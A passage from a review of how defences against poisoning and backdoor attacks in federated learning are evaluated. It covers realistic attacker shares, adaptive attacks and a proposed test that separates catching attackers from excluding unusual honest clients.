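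The benchmark's results also conflict with other tests. With the trimmed mean, its accuracy on IID MNIST averaged 75.1%, compared with 98.5% without an attack, whereas Khan and colleagues found that MNIST accuracy barely fell under attack with the same rule. They used only one attack, which probably explains part of the difference. Bucketing made Krum much worse in the benchmark but improved it in experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues. The benchmark's share of malicious clients may have been too high for bucketing to help.

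FLTrust had the highest average accuracy in the benchmark on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues credit this partly to its root data, which followed the same distribution as the clients' data. But Xie and colleagues found that FLTrust can remove many honest clients when data are very uneven. The benchmark measures only accuracy and attack success, so its results don't show whether this happened there.

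*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports that recent defences have hidden weaknesses, especially when only some clients take part in each round and attackers adapt their triggers. It also finds conditions in which older methods still work well enough.

### How many clients are likely to be malicious

Defence papers commonly assume that 10% to 40% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that such shares are unrealistic for large federations of phones. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. They proposed limiting the assumed share of malicious clients to 0.1% when attackers can change only the data on a phone, and to 0.01% when they must break into the phone to change its updates.

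At these shares of malicious clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by 0.1 to 2 points on three datasets. Model poisoning reduced it by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on a set of shopping records and 10 on FEMNIST. They describe plain averaging as highly robust, but a 10-point loss might be too much for some companies. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% malicious clients, robust aggregation rules lost less than a point of accuracy in most settings, and limiting the length of updates protected the model about as well as more elaborate methods. These tests covered untargeted attacks, not backdoors.

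Their limits also rely on the operator being able to stop attackers from enrolling fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at one dollar. In its example, an attacker spends $850 to add 850 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones, making a fifth of all clients malicious. Accuracy then falls by 7.5 points, even though the server limits the length of updates. With 179 fake clients (5% of the total), it falls by 1.4 points. The share of malicious clients to expect in practice therefore depends heavily on how well the operator checks new accounts.

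Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object to tests that place a fixed number of attackers in every round. In their own tests, 1% to 10% of clients are malicious, and the server draws clients at random. If a server draws ten of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four drawn in 99% of rounds. Without any defence, backdoors were less reliable under these more realistic conditions, and their success depended more on the dataset. Several still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

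Attacks may also weaken in very large federations. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, drawing 50 users per round. Under plain averaging, an untargeted attack seriously damaged the model when 20% of clients were malicious but had no effect when fewer than 2% were.

False positives matter more when so few clients are malicious. With 50 clients per round and 0.1% of them malicious, only about one round in twenty includes an attacker. At FedRoLA's rates, the server would flag about three honest clients per round. Over 1,500 rounds, it would remove about 4,800 honest updates and about 70 malicious ones.

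In a federation of ten hospitals, a single malicious member makes up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there because contracts bind the hospitals and professionals maintain their software. If they are right, most hospital federations will never contain an attacker, so the test results most relevant to them come from runs without one.

Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms that operators can use, and only three of them include protection against poisoning. All three offer Krum, which can discard much of the honest data when clients differ.

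### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Khan and colleagues warn that simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed signs, make a defence look stronger than it is. About 40% of the papers they surveyed used such attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues found that noise and reversed signs were among the most damaging attacks on average across the defences they tested. The two findings are compatible, because many of those defences are not designed to detect obvious outliers. An operator who has chosen one defence needs to know how it performs against its worst attack, which an average over defences does not show.

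Sophisticated attacks can also fail because they are poorly tuned, in which case withstanding them is only weak evidence that a defence works. On CIFAR-10, ALIE lowered average accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a formula that set the size of the malicious change too low.

The length of training also affects test results. In around 40% of the surveyed papers, clients sent a single gradient per round, which requires many more rounds than training for several local steps. Khan and colleagues cite a test on MNIST in which an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 such rounds. With several local steps and only 50 rounds, the same kind of attack lowered it from 98% to 96%. Faster training leaves attackers less time, although the extra local steps also increase client drift.

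Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are a harder test. Khan and colleagues designed one for FLDetector that keeps malicious updates close to what the server predicts. Against it, FLDetector missed some or all of the attackers in every setting but one. It also flagged many honest clients in some settings, so an adaptive attack can raise both kinds of error at once. FLARE, BoBa, GeminiGuard and EnCAgg all did well against adaptive attacks, but the researchers who built each defence also chose the attack. Independent attempts to defeat a method would be stronger evidence.

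Some tests exaggerate attacks instead. A backdoor may work in the final round but not in the rounds just before it, so Chen and colleagues average its success over the last tenth of training. They also check the model's ordinary accuracy. On a dataset of purchases, the split-trigger attack DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would probably notice.

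### A test that would separate detection from exclusion

A better test would check whether a defence reacts to malice or to any unusual update. It would run the same training three times with 100 clients, changing only ten of them. Those ten would be attackers in the first run, honest clients with a rare class in the second, and honest clients with common data in the third. The rare-class clients would be chosen so that their updates lie about as far from the average as the attackers' updates did. The hypothetical results below show how two detectors could differ.

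| Clients in the ten places | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 9 | 9 |
| Honest clients with a rare class | 1 | 9 |
| Honest clients with common data | 0 | 1 |

A test that used only attackers would give both detectors the same score. Detector B mostly finds unusual clients, and it would do the most harm in a federation without attackers.

The full experiment could run as follows:

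1. Use data divided among real sources, such as writers or hospitals, along with several simulated splits. Include some honest clients that resemble no one else and some small groups that resemble one another.
2. Rank the honest clients by how unusual their data are before training starts. The ranking should come from the data, for example from how many other clients hold the same classes, because a ranking based on updates would favour defences that use the same measure.
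3. Run the experiment with no attackers and with malicious shares from 0.1% to 30%. Do not tell the defence how many there are. In *FUSE*, the number of clients that the server may reject is four, which is also the number of attackers. Repeating such a test with no attackers and the same limit would show which honest clients the server rejects instead.
4. Use crude attacks, attacks that hide in the spread of honest updates, and attacks designed for the defence by people who did not build it. Choose the defence's settings on other data and keep them fixed.
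5. Compare the defence with plain averaging, with an ideal server that removes exactly the attackers, and with a server that removes the same number of clients at random.
6. Record how often the server flags each honest client and how much weight it gives each one. Report the results separately for the most ordinary and the most unusual clients, together with the share of clients that it excludes in more than half of their rounds.
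7. Measure accuracy for each class and each honest client, using test data from that client, including clients that the server removed.

Parts of this design already exist. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) evaluates defences by their accuracy with and without an attack, and *FUSE* checks whether its screening keeps the honest clients whose data the model handles worst.

If attackers copied the updates of rare-class clients exactly, no detector that relies only on updates could pass the test. The attacks should therefore range from obvious to nearly perfect imitations, with the false positive rate for rare-class clients reported at each level. An operator could then see how close the imitation must be before a detector that catches the attackers also rejects the rare-class clients.
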